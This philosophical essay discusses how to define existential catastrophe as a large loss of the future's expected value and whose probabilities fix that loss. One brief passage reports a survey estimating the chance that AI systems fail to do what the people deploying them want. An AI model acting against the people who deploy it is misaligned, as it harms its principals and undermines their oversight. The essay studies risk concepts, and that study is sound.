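# Existential catastrophe as a loss of expected value, and whose probabilities fix that value

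## The definition and the ideas it rests on

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that ruins humanity's long-term future, either by killing everyone or by trapping the survivors in a world far worse than the one they might have had. An existential risk is a risk of such an event. A definition that picks out the right events is hard to write. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that makes humanity lose a large fraction of the expected value of its future.

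The expected value of the future is an average over the ways it might go, found by multiplying the value of each possible future by its probability and adding the results. Suppose there are only two possible futures, a long and flourishing one worth 100 units and early extinction, worth 0. If early extinction has a probability of 1%, the expected value is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 = 99 units.

Suppose astronomers discover a large comet on course for Earth. On Monday, before the announcement, people put the probability of early extinction at 1%. On Tuesday, after it, they put the probability at 95%, and the expected value of the future has fallen by about 95%, to 5 units. Yet the discovery harmed nobody, because the comet was already on its way, and knowing about it gives people their only chance of deflecting it. If Tuesday's announcement counts as an existential catastrophe, something is wrong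 with the definition. Readers quickly noticed the problem. In a thread on *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* at the discussion forum LessWrong, one commenter raised the comet example, and another remarked that by this reasoning people should keep expected value high by not looking into existential risks at all.

The philosopher Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that how good each possible future would be stays fixed, so an event can change expected value only by changing the probabilities of those futures. The definition of existential catastrophe as a loss of expected value is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which probabilities count and what it takes for an event to change them.

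### From extinction to expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord began with the simplest definition, which equates existential catastrophe with extinction. This definition is clear and widely understood, but their Example A shows that it is too narrow. In the example, a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to stop any rebellion, leaving no chance of escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until ash from a supervolcano makes farming fail for decades and the last people die. On the extinction definition, the eruption is the catastrophe, but there was little left to lose by then because the regime had closed off every better future when it took power. Greaves lists other cases that don't involve early extinction, such as a nuclear war after which advanced civilization never returns, or climate change so severe that the Earth can permanently support far fewer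 people.

Nick Bostrom, who introduced the concept, defined an existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002) as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential." His 2013 version, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord discuss, covers threats of the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and of "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development." The word "premature" is needed because the heat death of the universe will eventually end any civilization. In *The precipice* (2020), Ord shortened the definition of an existential catastrophe to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential." He explains the loss of potential as lock-in, a state of the world that has become practically impossible to leave. This could be a world without people, one where civilization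 has collapsed and cannot recover, or one where civilization survives in a terrible form.

These definitions apply easily to Example A, where the takeover is the catastrophe because it permanently destroys humanity's potential. In Example B, a totalitarian regime also takes control, but there is a slight chance that humanity will someday escape. Bostrom's wording doesn't settle whether this takeover is an existential catastrophe, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord find both answers odd. If it isn't one, the term leaves out an event that people should try to prevent for the same reasons as the takeover in Example A. If it is one, there is the awkward possibility that humanity gets lucky, overthrows the regime and flourishes, in which case the loss was not permanent.

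They explain the problem by saying that "potential isn't binary." The takeover in Example B greatly damages humanity's prospects without ending them, so a definition needs a quantity that can fall by degrees. Their definition (iii) therefore defines an existential catastrophe as an "event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value."

Suppose, for example, that before the takeover the flourishing future, worth 100 units, had a probability of 80%, and that a future under the regime is worth no more than early extinction. The takeover cuts the probability of flourishing to 1%. Expected value falls from 80 units to 1, a loss of almost 99%, so the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe whatever happens later. If humanity escapes, expected value jumps back up, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential eucatastrophe. If the chance of escape disappears instead,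 the last unit of expected value is lost too, and they count that as a second existential catastrophe.

The second verdict rests on an unstated assumption that life under the regime is worth next to nothing. If it is worth 5 units instead of 0, the takeover leaves 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95 units, and losing the last chance of escape removes only 0.95 of them, or about 16%. On these figures the takeover is still a catastrophe, but the later loss of any chance of escape probably is not.

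Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" in the definition to mean whatever we care about and want in the world, and they leave it to ethics to determine what that is. They say briefly which probabilities "expected" refers to: "Here we are thinking of objective probabilities." One of them explained in the LessWrong thread that they chose objective probabilities so that discoveries like the comet would not count as catastrophes.

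### Why "potential" needs probabilities too

Most of the literature defines existential catastrophe in terms of lost potential, but that definition still involves probabilities. Ord addresses Example B in a passage quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, an explainer from the research group Convergence Analysis. He extends his definition to nearly complete destruction of potential, including cases where "there remains some remote chance of recovery." This is sensible, but "remote" describes a probability. A regime with a remote chance of recovery counts and one with a good chance presumably doesn't, so someone still has to decide whose estimate of that chance to use. Ord deliberately declined to define exactly how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential.

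Greaves takes up that question by testing three meanings of "potential" on a sharper version of Example B. In it, a global dictatorship takes over, and its structure and advanced technology make it very likely to last until humanity goes extinct. There is around a 1% chance that someone overthrows it.

If potential means the value of the best future that remains possible, then the takeover in the earlier example is no catastrophe, which is hard to believe. The best possible future was worth 100 before the takeover and can still be reached afterwards through the hatch, so potential has not dropped. An answer in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *How would you define existential risk* makes the same general objection, that some clear existential catastrophes destroy expectations without reducing potential.

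Greaves also objects to the same reading because, strictly speaking, it may be that no future ever becomes impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle recreate humanity atom for atom. If so, the best possible future never gets any worse, and even extinction does not reduce potential. One could count only live possibilities, but Greaves answers that a possibility is live because its probability is not negligible, so the reading would then depend on probability.

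We could instead define potential as expected value. The takeover then reduces potential from 80 to 1, which is the right result, and the definition in terms of potential becomes equivalent to definition (iii).

The remaining option, which Ord considered in a note, is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best course of action open to it. This is closer to the ordinary use of "potential", since a student's potential is what she could do if she worked, which may have little to do with what she is likely to do. Greaves rejects this option because many of the scenarios that worry people are catastrophes because nobody expects humanity to act well in them. It would assume away a dictatorship, for example, because dictators who behaved as well as possible would hand back power.

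She does not discuss a narrower version that assumes good behavior only from the regime's subjects. That version would handle the escape hatch case, since by stipulation even the subjects' best efforts might succeed only 1% of the time. But it would need a rule for deciding whose good behavior to assume, and it would still average over probabilities.

Greaves concludes that potential, properly understood, is equivalent to expected value. She concedes that her argument isn't conclusive, since it works by elimination and someone may yet propose a fourth meaning. But any such meaning would have to distinguish a regime with a 1% chance of escape from one with a 90% chance, and it is hard to see how it could do that without using those probabilities.

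### Credence, evidence and chance

"Probability" can refer to at least three things here. One is credence, a person's actual degree of belief, whether or not it is rational. If a man is 90% sure that the world will end this year, his credence is 90%, even if he has no grounds for it.

An evidential probability is the probability that a body of evidence supports. Greaves treats it as a matter of fact, even when people struggle to work it out. For most purposes, we can think of it as the credence a rational person with exactly that evidence would have. It varies with the evidence, so it can differ between two people or change for one person from one day to the next.

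An objective chance is a feature of the world and doesn't depend on what anyone knows. The standard example is a fair coin, which has a one-half chance of landing heads. A complete description of the coin's motion might in principle fix how it lands, but Greaves holds that the chance is still one-half in a perfectly good sense, because theories above the level of fundamental physics include chances of their own. These are called macro-level chances.

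In the comet example, credence, evidential probability and objective chance can all differ. Suppose that by Sunday the astronomers have recorded the comet's position on several nights, but no one has yet computed its orbit. Everybody's credence in an impact is tiny. The evidential probability may already be high, because the recorded positions support an impact. The objective chance is also high, and was high before anyone observed the comet. When an astronomer computes the orbit, credences rise sharply. The evidential probability need not change, since she has only worked out what the evidence already supported, and the objective chance stays the same because her calculation doesn't affect the comet. Expected value therefore drops sharply that day if it is computed from credences, but hardly changes if it is computed from objective chances.

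A separate choice is whether to judge an event ex ante, by its prospects before anyone knows the outcome, or ex post, by what in fact happens. For example, a dictatorship might look certain to last forever but collapse after ten years. Ex ante, the takeover was a disaster because it destroyed nearly all the expected value of the future. Ex post, it gave humanity ten bad years, which is terrible but much less bad than losing the whole future.

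Definition (iii) is ex ante. Greaves thinks it would also be reasonable to define an existential catastrophe ex post, as an event that in fact brings about the loss of a large fraction of the future's value. Under that definition, people living through a takeover could never be certain that it was an existential catastrophe. On the day the dictatorship with the escape hatch takes power, they could say only that one has happened with a probability of about 99%. That is an uncomfortable way to talk, but hardly absurd, and the ex post definition avoids the escapee's problem in Example B because whether the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe depends on whether anyone actually escapes.

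### Probability in two places

Writers often use "existential risk" for both the danger and the disaster itself. Convergence Analysis gives the example of a paper on pandemics that assigns certain outbreaks a one in ten thousand chance "of causing an existential risk." Taken literally, this means that most such outbreaks carry no risk of extinction, which can't be right. The figure is presumably meant to be the chance of the catastrophe itself.

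Distinguishing an existential catastrophe from the risk of one matters more than usual under an expected-value definition, because probability then enters twice. Someone who puts the risk of a permanent dictatorship this century at 2% is giving the probability of an event. Calling that event an existential catastrophe requires other probabilities, which set the expected value of the future with and without the dictatorship. An extinction definition involves only the probability of the event, as does an ex post definition, which treats the loss as a fact about how history goes.

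Before the first atomic test, in 1945, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, so the objective chance was zero. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, the first that humans made, because given what people knew there was some subjective probability of disaster, and people have to act on subjective probabilities. This is compatible with Cotton-Barratt and Ord's preference for objective probabilities, which concerns how to determine whether an event is a catastrophe. Bostrom is discussing how likely the atmosphere was to ignite, and it was already clear that ignition would be a catastrophe.

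One can combine the two views by using one's own evidence to estimate how likely an event is to ruin humanity's objective chances. The puzzle in the comet case is whether the astronomers' announcement ruined anything. That depends on which probabilities are used to define "catastrophe," not on how probable the announcement was.

Those probabilities also bear on what people should do under Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that people acting for the impartial good should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome," meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Anyone who follows the rule needs to know which outcomes are OK. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) rejects the rule, arguing that people can also do a great deal to improve the futures in which no catastrophe occurs.

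## Measuring the loss

Under definition (iii), an event counts as an existential catastrophe if it removes a large fraction of expected value. That wording leaves open how large the fraction must be and what it is a fraction of. Greaves makes it precise with a test. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(now) − E(C) > α × [E(now) − E(X)]

E(now) is the expected value of the world as things stand. E(C) is its expected value once the probabilities take account of C, and E(X) is what it would be if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. The left side is the fall in expected value due to C. The bracket on the right is the value that immediate extinction would destroy, which is what Greaves means by the value of humanity's future. α is the fraction of that value that must be lost for C to count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves gives several versions of the test, all with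 this form, that use different probabilities and get from E(now) to E(C) in different ways.

Suppose the expected value of the world is 100 units, a dictatorship would cut it to 8, and immediate extinction would cut it to 0. The dictatorship would destroy 92 of the 100 units that extinction would destroy, or 92% of the value of humanity's future. That loss meets the threshold α whether α is 50% or 90%. A slightly milder regime that left 12 units would meet only the 50% threshold. A regime that tortured its subjects might bring expected value down to −50, a loss of 150%. Losses can exceed 100% because some futures are worse than no future at all.

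Greaves suggests 90% for α and says that 50% would also be reasonable. She accepts this looseness because the ordinary concept of an existential catastrophe is vague about how much must be lost, and a good definition should share that vagueness. She also allows anyone who prefers another theory of decisions under uncertainty to replace E, the expected value, with that theory's measure of how good the prospects are.

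### Why extinction is the baseline

Comparing two differences in value works even if the scale of value has no natural zero. The Celsius scale has none, so 10°C is not half as hot as 20°C. But a drop from 20°C to 10°C is half as big as a drop from 20°C to 0°C, and it is still half as big in Fahrenheit. Dividing the fall in expected value by expected value itself would be unreliable on such a scale. It gives the same answer in the example only because extinction is worth 0 there.

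Subtracting the baseline also removes value that has nothing to do with us. Suppose aliens whom humanity will never meet have happy lives worth 1,000 units. The takeover then cuts the expected value of the world from 1,100 to 1,008 units, or by about 8%, which doesn't look like a catastrophe. But human extinction would leave the aliens' 1,000 units in place, so humanity's future is still worth 100 units, and the takeover still destroys 92% of that. Humanity's effects on other animals do count, because they depend on whether humanity survives. Greaves doesn't explain why the imagined extinction has to be painless. Presumably it is because the suffering of the dying would otherwise make the bracket larger, although that suffering has nothing to do with how good the future would have been.

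This test measures the value of whole histories, including the past, not just the future. To see why, suppose humanity is certain to have 1,000 good years, worth one unit each, and then to end. After 600 of them, the remaining future is worth 400 units, 60% less than at the start, even though nothing has gone wrong. But the whole history is worth 1,000 units throughout, so there is no loss by this test.

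The baseline changes as the years pass. Extinction in year 600 would leave a history worth 600 units, so by then the value of humanity's future is 1,000 − 600 = 400. If an event in that year leaves humanity only 50 more years, it cuts the value of the whole history from 1,000 to 650. The loss is 350 of the remaining 400 units, or 87.5%.

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord (2023) also considers all of history. He plots humanity's value at each moment as a curve and measures a change by the area between the old curve and the new one. The past lies under both curves, so it cancels out. Greaves considers value from a given date onwards only when she discusses whether the loss must also be permanent.

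### Where the fraction misleads

Losing most of the value of humanity's future is plainly terrible when that value is large, but when little value is left, even a small loss can count as losing most of it. Greaves doesn't work through most of the cases below, but they follow from her formula.

Suppose that, a generation after the dictatorship cut expected value from 100 to 8, the regime closes off the remaining ways of escape, and expected value falls to 0.5. This destroys 94% of what was left, so it counts as an existential catastrophe at either threshold, just as the takeover did. But it removes 7.5 units, while the takeover removed 92. Counting both as existential catastrophes hides this difference. Cutting the probability of the takeover by one percentage point would do about twelve times as much good as cutting the probability of the later event by the same amount.

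Similarly, suppose humanity has a long and happy history that would end in year 1,000 anyway, but a comet kills everyone in year 990. The comet destroys all of the remaining future, so it passes the test at any α, although it removes only 1% of the value the whole history would have had.

An event can also fail the test because people already expected it. Suppose a flourishing future is worth 100 units, life under a dictatorship is worth 5, and extinction is worth 0. If a dictatorial takeover had a probability of 1%, expected value was about 99, and the takeover destroys 95% of it. If the takeover had a probability of 95%, expected value was already down to 9.75. The takeover then removes only 4.75 units, or 49%, so it isn't an existential catastrophe even at α = 50%, although the regime is just as bad. Greaves notes more generally that a nearly certain event is close to being the status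 quo, so expected value changes very little when it happens.

Losses below the threshold can add up. If three events each remove 40% of the remaining expected value of humanity's future, that value falls from 100 to 60, then to 36, then to 21.6. Together they destroy 78% of it, yet none of them counts as an existential catastrophe at α = 50%. At α = 90%, two successive losses of 80% wouldn't count either, though they leave only 4 units out of 100. If each series were treated as a single long event, the three losses of 40% would count at α = 50% and the two losses of 80% would count at either threshold. But whether an existential catastrophe had happened would then depend on how historians divide the past into events.

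The fraction measures loss worst when good and bad futures nearly cancel out. Suppose two possible futures, worth 100 and −98, each have a probability of 50%. Expected value is 50 − 49 = 1. If some event, perhaps a close election, lowers the probability of the good future to 49.5%, expected value falls to 49.5 − 49.49 = 0.01, a loss of 99%. If the bad future had been worth 0, the same shift would have lowered expected value from 50 to 49.5, a loss of 1%. The absolute losses, 0.99 and 0.5, differ by a factor of about two, but the fractions differ by a factor of 99 because expected value in the first case was only 1 to begin with.

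If expected value is below the baseline, the test stops making sense. Suppose expected value is −10 and extinction is worth 0. The value of humanity's future is then −10, and at α = 50% the right side of the inequality is −5. An event that changes nothing causes a fall of 0, which is greater than −5, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. An event that raises expected value from −10 to −6 also counts, because it causes a fall of −4. Extinction doesn't count, because it raises expected value by 10.

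Some views put expected value below the baseline. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes one on which value has an upper limit but no lower limit, and a pleasant society in our own solar system would nearly reach the upper limit. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach. If the chance that someone eventually fills them with suffering is more than about one in 10²², humanity's survival has negative expected value on this view.

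Greaves uses extinction as a benchmark of badness, and she says that her test will pick out very bad events only if premature extinction is enormously bad. She assumes that it is, but acknowledges that people dispute this. Some think an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, which makes it unclear how bad it is that future people never exist. Others care much more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness, or think that humans do so much harm to other animals that the world would be better without them. Such people may still regard a permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, but they need another benchmark. For those worried about animals, Greaves suggests considering only the intrinsic value of human lives and asking how much of that value extinction would destroy, but she doesn't try to find a benchmark that works for everyone.

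The assumption removes the negative case, but it doesn't clearly remove the case with futures worth 100 and −98. Extinction there reduces expected value by only one unit, but that is still enormously bad if a unit is a trillion happy lives. The definition could require a minimum absolute loss as well as a large fractional loss. That would exclude the comet in year 990 and perhaps the last stages of a dictatorship, but someone would have to choose the minimum, and it wouldn't exclude a close election if the stakes were large enough.

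### How large is large?

The vagueness of α became a practical problem when researchers tried to estimate existential risk. In *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Bensinger (2021) surveyed about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, asking how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been." One question was about the effects of too little technical safety research, and the other was about AI systems that didn't do what the people deploying them wanted. The 44 people who replied gave average answers of about 30% and 40%, respectively.

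One respondent found the phrase "drastically less" confusing because it could describe either a ruined world or a future that is much better than the present but could have been better still. The respondent tried to give an answer between the two, and said that it would have been lower for the first meaning and higher for the second.

A reader raised the same doubt in the comments on the survey, asking whether a future 99.9% as good as possible would count as drastically worse. Bensinger replied that it would not, but that he would count the loss of 10% of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe. The reader could imagine some people regarding such a future as basically a success. Another commenter pointed to Ord's statement that after an existential catastrophe "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains," which suggests that the loss would have to be nearer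 90%.

Bensinger thought it odd not to call a 40% loss an existential catastrophe. He had needed to distinguish 40% losses from 0.4% losses more often than 90% losses from 40% losses. He accepted that Bostrom's usage seemed closer to Ord's, and suggested "hyperastronomical catastrophe" as a name for losses of 5% or more. The other commenter preferred the existing term "trajectory change," with a figure attached. Bensinger also defended leaving the threshold vague in the survey, on the grounds that if failures with advanced AI would nearly always destroy 98% or more of the future's value, it hardly matters whether the threshold is 50% or 80%.

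He had a good reason for wanting some fraction, though. Galaxies are receding from us, and he estimates that each day's delay in settling the universe puts hundreds of thousands of stars beyond our reach. In absolute terms, almost anything that slows humanity down would be a disaster, so the absolute size of a loss isn't enough to identify existential catastrophes.

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different losses. The survey question compares the future with what it could have been, while Greaves's test compares expected value before and after an event. Suppose the best achievable future is worth 1,000 units, but people expect only 100. If humanity then ends up on course for 900, that is 10% short of the best but nine times what people expected. Bensinger might call that an existential catastrophe. On Greaves's test there has been no loss, so it wouldn't count as an existential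 catastrophe for any choice of α.

### Doing without the category

If the threshold is arbitrary and the fraction sometimes misleads, perhaps people should compare expected values directly instead of asking which events are existential catastrophes. Arepo (2022) argues for something close to this in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*. Arepo thinks categories should mark differences of kind, like that between plants and animals, not of degree, like that between mountains and hills. Existential catastrophes differ from lesser setbacks only in degree.

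People usually define an existential catastrophe more sharply as one from which humanity can't recover. But recovery is a matter of probability, and Arepo thinks that even the 2008 financial crisis made early extinction slightly more likely. Our present chances may also be so poor that we already count as being in an "unrecoverable" state. Whichever labels people use, they have to estimate how much each event changes expected value before deciding what to work on.

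The philosopher William MacAskill makes a related complaint in comments on Ord's trajectory paper. The value of the future is its average value over time multiplied by how long it lasts. MacAskill thinks the duration may well be close to all-or-nothing, since humanity could die out within a thousand years or survive for billions, so a focus on "drastic" changes suits duration. But the average value could lie anywhere between the best and worst possible, so there is no reason to ignore moderate changes to it. In his view, the term "existential risk" blurs the distinction between duration and average value.

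MacAskill and Guive Assadi develop this argument in *Beyond Existential Risk* to criticize Maxipok, the rule of maximizing the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. In one of their examples, small terrorist groups have acquired weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would lock in authoritarian controls that make the future 5% less valuable at every later time. Maxipok favors the world government, even though it is the worse option.

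To show what has gone wrong, they split the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability that there is no existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if there is none, on a scale where catastrophe is worth 0. P₀ and K₀ are the values under the status quo, and P₁ and K₁ the values if someone takes the action. The action's overall impact is

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

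MacAskill and Assadi call the first term existential impact and the second trajectory impact. If the future is worth 100 units without the world government, the government's existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit. Its trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5 units, so it does 4 units of net harm. A 5% loss is far below any α that Greaves considers, yet here it outweighs the benefit of removing an extinction risk.

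They then restate Maxipok as the claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best on existential impact. For example, an action with 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might need to have at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. This would be true if futures fell into two clusters, one nearly worthless and one very good, and no action could lead to anything in between. They call this assumption Dichotomy. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

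MacAskill and Assadi doubt that nearly all possible futures are either close to the best possible or close to worthless. One reason is that different groups may divide space among themselves. If some groups use their share well and others waste it, the future could have any fraction of its possible value, and a small change in who gets what would change that fraction. They propose that people work on "grand challenges," where decisions alter the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. But *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of their argument, stresses that the argument doesn't make reducing existential risk any less valuable in absolute terms.

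The threshold for a grand challenge is much lower, but it is still a fraction of expected value, so it has some of the same problems. If two equally likely futures are worth 100 and −98, a shift in probability of about five in a million would be enough to meet it. Arepo's proposal would go further by replacing the threshold with estimates of expected value.

Replying to MacAskill and Assadi on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cotton-Barratt said he sees Maxipok as a heuristic that will sometimes give the wrong answer, and that people should judge it by how often it does better than the alternatives. He wasn't sure he would have accepted their precise version of Maxipok even when he generally agreed with the rule. To give it up, he would want practical guidance for finding better actions, not just an argument that they exist. Another commenter added that rival powers might agree not to end the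 world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in.

Cotton-Barratt also finds a weaker form of Dichotomy plausible. He suspects that most things that could become locked in, with predictable and harmful effects on the long-term future, would leave humanity with less than 10% of the value it would otherwise have had. These would themselves be existential catastrophes at either of Greaves's thresholds. He allows for exceptions, such as a universe divided between a civilization that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

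If he is right, the category captures most of what matters and the choice of α makes little difference. If moderate losses are common, a rule that covers only existential catastrophes will miss many of them. The sources offer thought experiments and judgments on this question, but little direct evidence. Still, the world government example shows that the category can't replace a comparison of expected values when the two conflict.

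Comparing expected values directly still requires probabilities. With a 1% risk of extinction, the status quo is worth 99 units and the world government 95. With a 10% risk, the status quo is worth 90, and the world government is the better choice. Two governments that agreed on the value of each future could therefore reach opposite decisions because one thought terrorists were more dangerous.

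## Whose credences or evidence count

Because people assign different probabilities, they can also disagree about whether an existential catastrophe has happened. In a case Greaves calls Secret lock-in, a dictatorship takes over the world, and powerful AI makes its rule permanent. Only the dictators' inner circle knows that the rule is permanent. Everyone else sees a tyranny like any other and reasonably hopes to overthrow it.

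Greaves gives no numbers, so suppose the takeover comes as a surprise and that beforehand everyone puts the expected value of the future at 80 units, with extinction worth 0. If the regime is locked in, the future is worth 5 units. If it isn't, the regime will soon fall and the expected value of the future will return to 80 units. An insider knows that the technology would make any such regime permanent. On her evidence, the takeover cuts expected value from 80 to 5, a loss of 94%. An ordinary citizen gives lock-in a probability of 10%. On his evidence, expected value falls to 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 80 = 72.5 units, a loss of about 9%.

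The takeover is an existential catastrophe at either threshold, 50% or 90%, according to the insider's figures, but falls far short of both according to the citizen's. The citizen would have to give lock-in a probability above 53% to reach the lower threshold and above 96% to reach the higher one.

### From the speaker to an outside observer

The simplest rule is to use the actual credences of whoever is speaking. People know roughly what they believe, and they act on it. But under this rule, speakers could almost never be wrong about whether something is an existential catastrophe. A loyal follower who is certain that the dictator will hold free elections next spring could truthfully say that the takeover is not an existential catastrophe, and an astrologer who is sure that next month's eclipse will destroy civilization could truthfully call the eclipse one.

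The speaker's evidence is a better guide, because the follower and the astrologer have no good evidence for what they believe. Greaves's preferred definition uses the evidential probabilities of a particular evaluator at a particular time. She accepts that an event can therefore be an existential catastrophe relative to one person but not another, and she doesn't try to settle who the evaluator should be.

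This doesn't help with the insider and the citizen, who both reason well from what they know. If the regime keeps its secret, generations of its subjects could be right, on their own evidence, to deny that the takeover was an existential catastrophe, even though they live in the ruined future it produced. Greaves thinks a sufficiently dire and permanent dictatorship should count as an existential catastrophe even if people rationally keep believing that recovery will come soon.

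Her definition can give that answer if we describe the event more fully. Even on the citizen's evidence, a takeover by a permanently locked-in regime would leave only 5 units. He and the insider agree that such a takeover would be an existential catastrophe, but he lacks evidence that the one he has just lived through installed such a regime.

Greaves also mentions the evidence of humanity as a whole. This would give everyone the same verdict, which seems fitting for an event that affects everyone. But it isn't obvious whether humanity knows something that only some people know. MacFarlane (2008) distinguishes several possible meanings of group knowledge in *Epistemic Modals Are Assessment-Sensitive*, a paper about the word "might." Perhaps every member has to know the fact, or perhaps one is enough. A stricter standard also requires everyone to know that the others know it, and so on. A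 looser one counts anything that follows from what the members know between them.

The takeover is an existential catastrophe if one person's knowledge is enough, because the insider's counts, but not if everyone has to know. Pooling can also produce knowledge that no individual has. MacFarlane takes an example from the philosopher Paul Teller, in which one detective knows that the victim's nephew was ten miles away all evening, and another knows that the murder happened between 7 and 8. They can clear the nephew together, but neither can alone. Similarly, one engineer might know that shutting down the regime's control system takes two keys, while another knows that someone has melted one of them down. Humanity's pooled evidence then establishes lock-in, though no one knows about it.

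Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, instead takes the probability of a risk to be roughly the credence that "an ideally reasonable observer" should have, given the evidence currently available. In his example, even an empty cave is unsafe in the sense that matters for your decision if you can't tell whether a hungry lion lives there, and it may be rational to stay out.

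Bostrom's observer corrects bad reasoning without needing to know the future, but it is unclear what evidence counts as "available." The lock-in plans are available to the insider, and perhaps to a citizen willing to break into the office that holds them. MacFarlane discusses a similar case from Ian Hacking. The mate of a salvage ship misreads an old log and says a wreck may lie in a certain bay, when a careful reading would put it at least 30 miles further south. Hacking concludes that the mate was wrong even though nobody knew better, because the log was there to check. MacFarlane replies that the mate could sensibly say the wreck might be in either place and suggest checking the log before diving. If the unread log already counted, the mate would have no right to call both places possible until he had read it.

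Cotton-Barratt has suggested imagining an outside observer who is well informed but doesn't know everything. Such an observer could know about the lock-in even if nobody on Earth did, so the takeover would still count as an existential catastrophe. The citizen could then say there is a 10% chance that the takeover is an existential catastrophe, and the insider could say it certainly is one. This is a natural way for them to talk, and they would be giving different answers to the same question. On the evaluator-relative reading, the citizen could be certain that the takeover was not an existential catastrophe relative to his evidence, even while giving lock-in a 10% chance.

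It is hard to decide how much the outside observer should know. Suppose a regime will last forever unless one particular guard changes sides. People who know him think there is a 1% chance of that, but in fact he will change sides. An observer who knows this will see a short dictatorship followed by recovery, while one who doesn't will see a loss of more than 90% of expected value. An observer who knew everything would give the actual future a probability of 1, so expected value would just be the value of what happens. The observer has to know about the technology but not about the guard, and "well informed" doesn't specify which facts to include.

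### The atomic test, before and after

Bostrom counts the first atomic test as an existential risk, although it could never have ignited the atmosphere. But whether it was one may depend on which of his two accounts of probability is used. In 2002 he used the best current subjective estimate, while in 2013 he used the credence of an ideally reasonable observer. If the physics known in 1945 already ruled out ignition, an observer who could work out all the consequences of that physics would have seen no risk.

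Bostrom probably doesn't have such a perfect calculator in mind, since he wants estimates of risk to allow for mistakes in the analysis. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the calculation is seriously flawed, in which case the chance of disaster is 1%. The overall chance is then about one in 100,000, or ten thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. So the physicists could have had some reason to worry even if their calculations were excellent.

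It is less clear that the physicists' evidence should also decide whether the test was a catastrophe. Suppose their evidence had supported a 60% chance of ignition, and they had gone ahead anyway. On that evidence, the detonation would have removed 60% of the expected value of the future, which makes it an existential catastrophe at α = 50%. This would have been the right warning to give the day before, and they should have called off the test. But the atmosphere would not have ignited, so the detonation would count as an existential catastrophe even though it did no damage to the future.

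Bostrom argues that people must base decisions on what they know. That is a good reason to use their evidence when deciding what to prevent, but not a reason to use it when describing afterwards what happened. An outside observer who understood the physics would have said that the detonation caused no loss, but the physicists could reasonably have said beforehand that there was a 60% chance it would be a catastrophe.

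### Do the insider and the citizen disagree?

Suppose the insider tells a colleague that the takeover is an existential catastrophe, and the citizen tells a neighbor that it isn't. If each is talking about their own evidence, both are right, and they don't seem to disagree. Philosophers and linguists have long argued about a similar puzzle with "might" and "probably."

In one of MacFarlane's examples, Sally says that Joe might be in Boston. George replies that Joe can't be there, because he saw him in Berkeley an hour ago, and Sally admits that she was wrong. If she had meant only that nothing she knew ruled out Boston, she would have had nothing to take back. She would also have taken her remark back if a stranger had stepped out of the closet with the same news, and someone listening to a recording a year later could still judge it false. This suggests that she wasn't just talking about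 what she and George knew between them, either.

Each of these cases enlarges the group whose knowledge matters, until it includes everyone who will ever consider the claim. It was reasonable for Sally to say that Joe might be in Boston, but with a group that large she would have been unjustified in saying it, because she had no idea what all those people knew.

MacFarlane finds the same tension in an argument by Huw Price about "probably." A surgeon can tell a patient that an operation has probably succeeded, while admitting that painful and expensive tests would settle the matter. She can't mean that success is probable given all obtainable evidence. But if you tell me that it will probably snow and I disagree, I may be telling you what my evidence supports rather than disputing what yours does.

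The citizen's position is much like Sally's. If the insider leaked the lock-in plans, the citizen would most likely say that he had been wrong about the takeover. It would be strange for him to insist that he had been right until that morning. But if his claim had been about humanity's pooled evidence, he should never have made it, because he knew that dictators keep secrets.

MacFarlane's solution is relativism, on which the truth of such a claim depends on the information of whoever is assessing it. In the takeover case, the citizen's denial is true relative to his own information and false relative to the insider's. After the leak, it is false relative to his information too, so he should withdraw it, although he did nothing wrong by making it. The two really disagree, because no single assessor could accept both claims.

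Von Fintel and Gillies (2011), in *'Might' Made Right*, argue instead that it is often indeterminate whose information a speaker has in mind. MacFarlane (2010), in *Epistemic Modals*, calls their view "cloudy contextualism." On this view, a speaker who says "might" puts forward a cloud of claims about her own information, her listener's, and what they know together. She needs good grounds for only one of these claims. Her listener can reject the remark if he thinks the strongest claim he has an opinion about is false. She can then back down, or say she only meant what she herself knew.

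This describes fairly well how the citizen might respond to the leak, but the theory doesn't apply as neatly to expected value. A larger group knows more and rules out more possibilities, so claims about what "might" be true get stronger as the group grows. But adding evidence can move an estimate of lost expected value in either direction. The insider's evidence raises the citizen's estimate of the loss from 9% to 94%, but a different insider might know that the regime was about to collapse, and that evidence could lower it.

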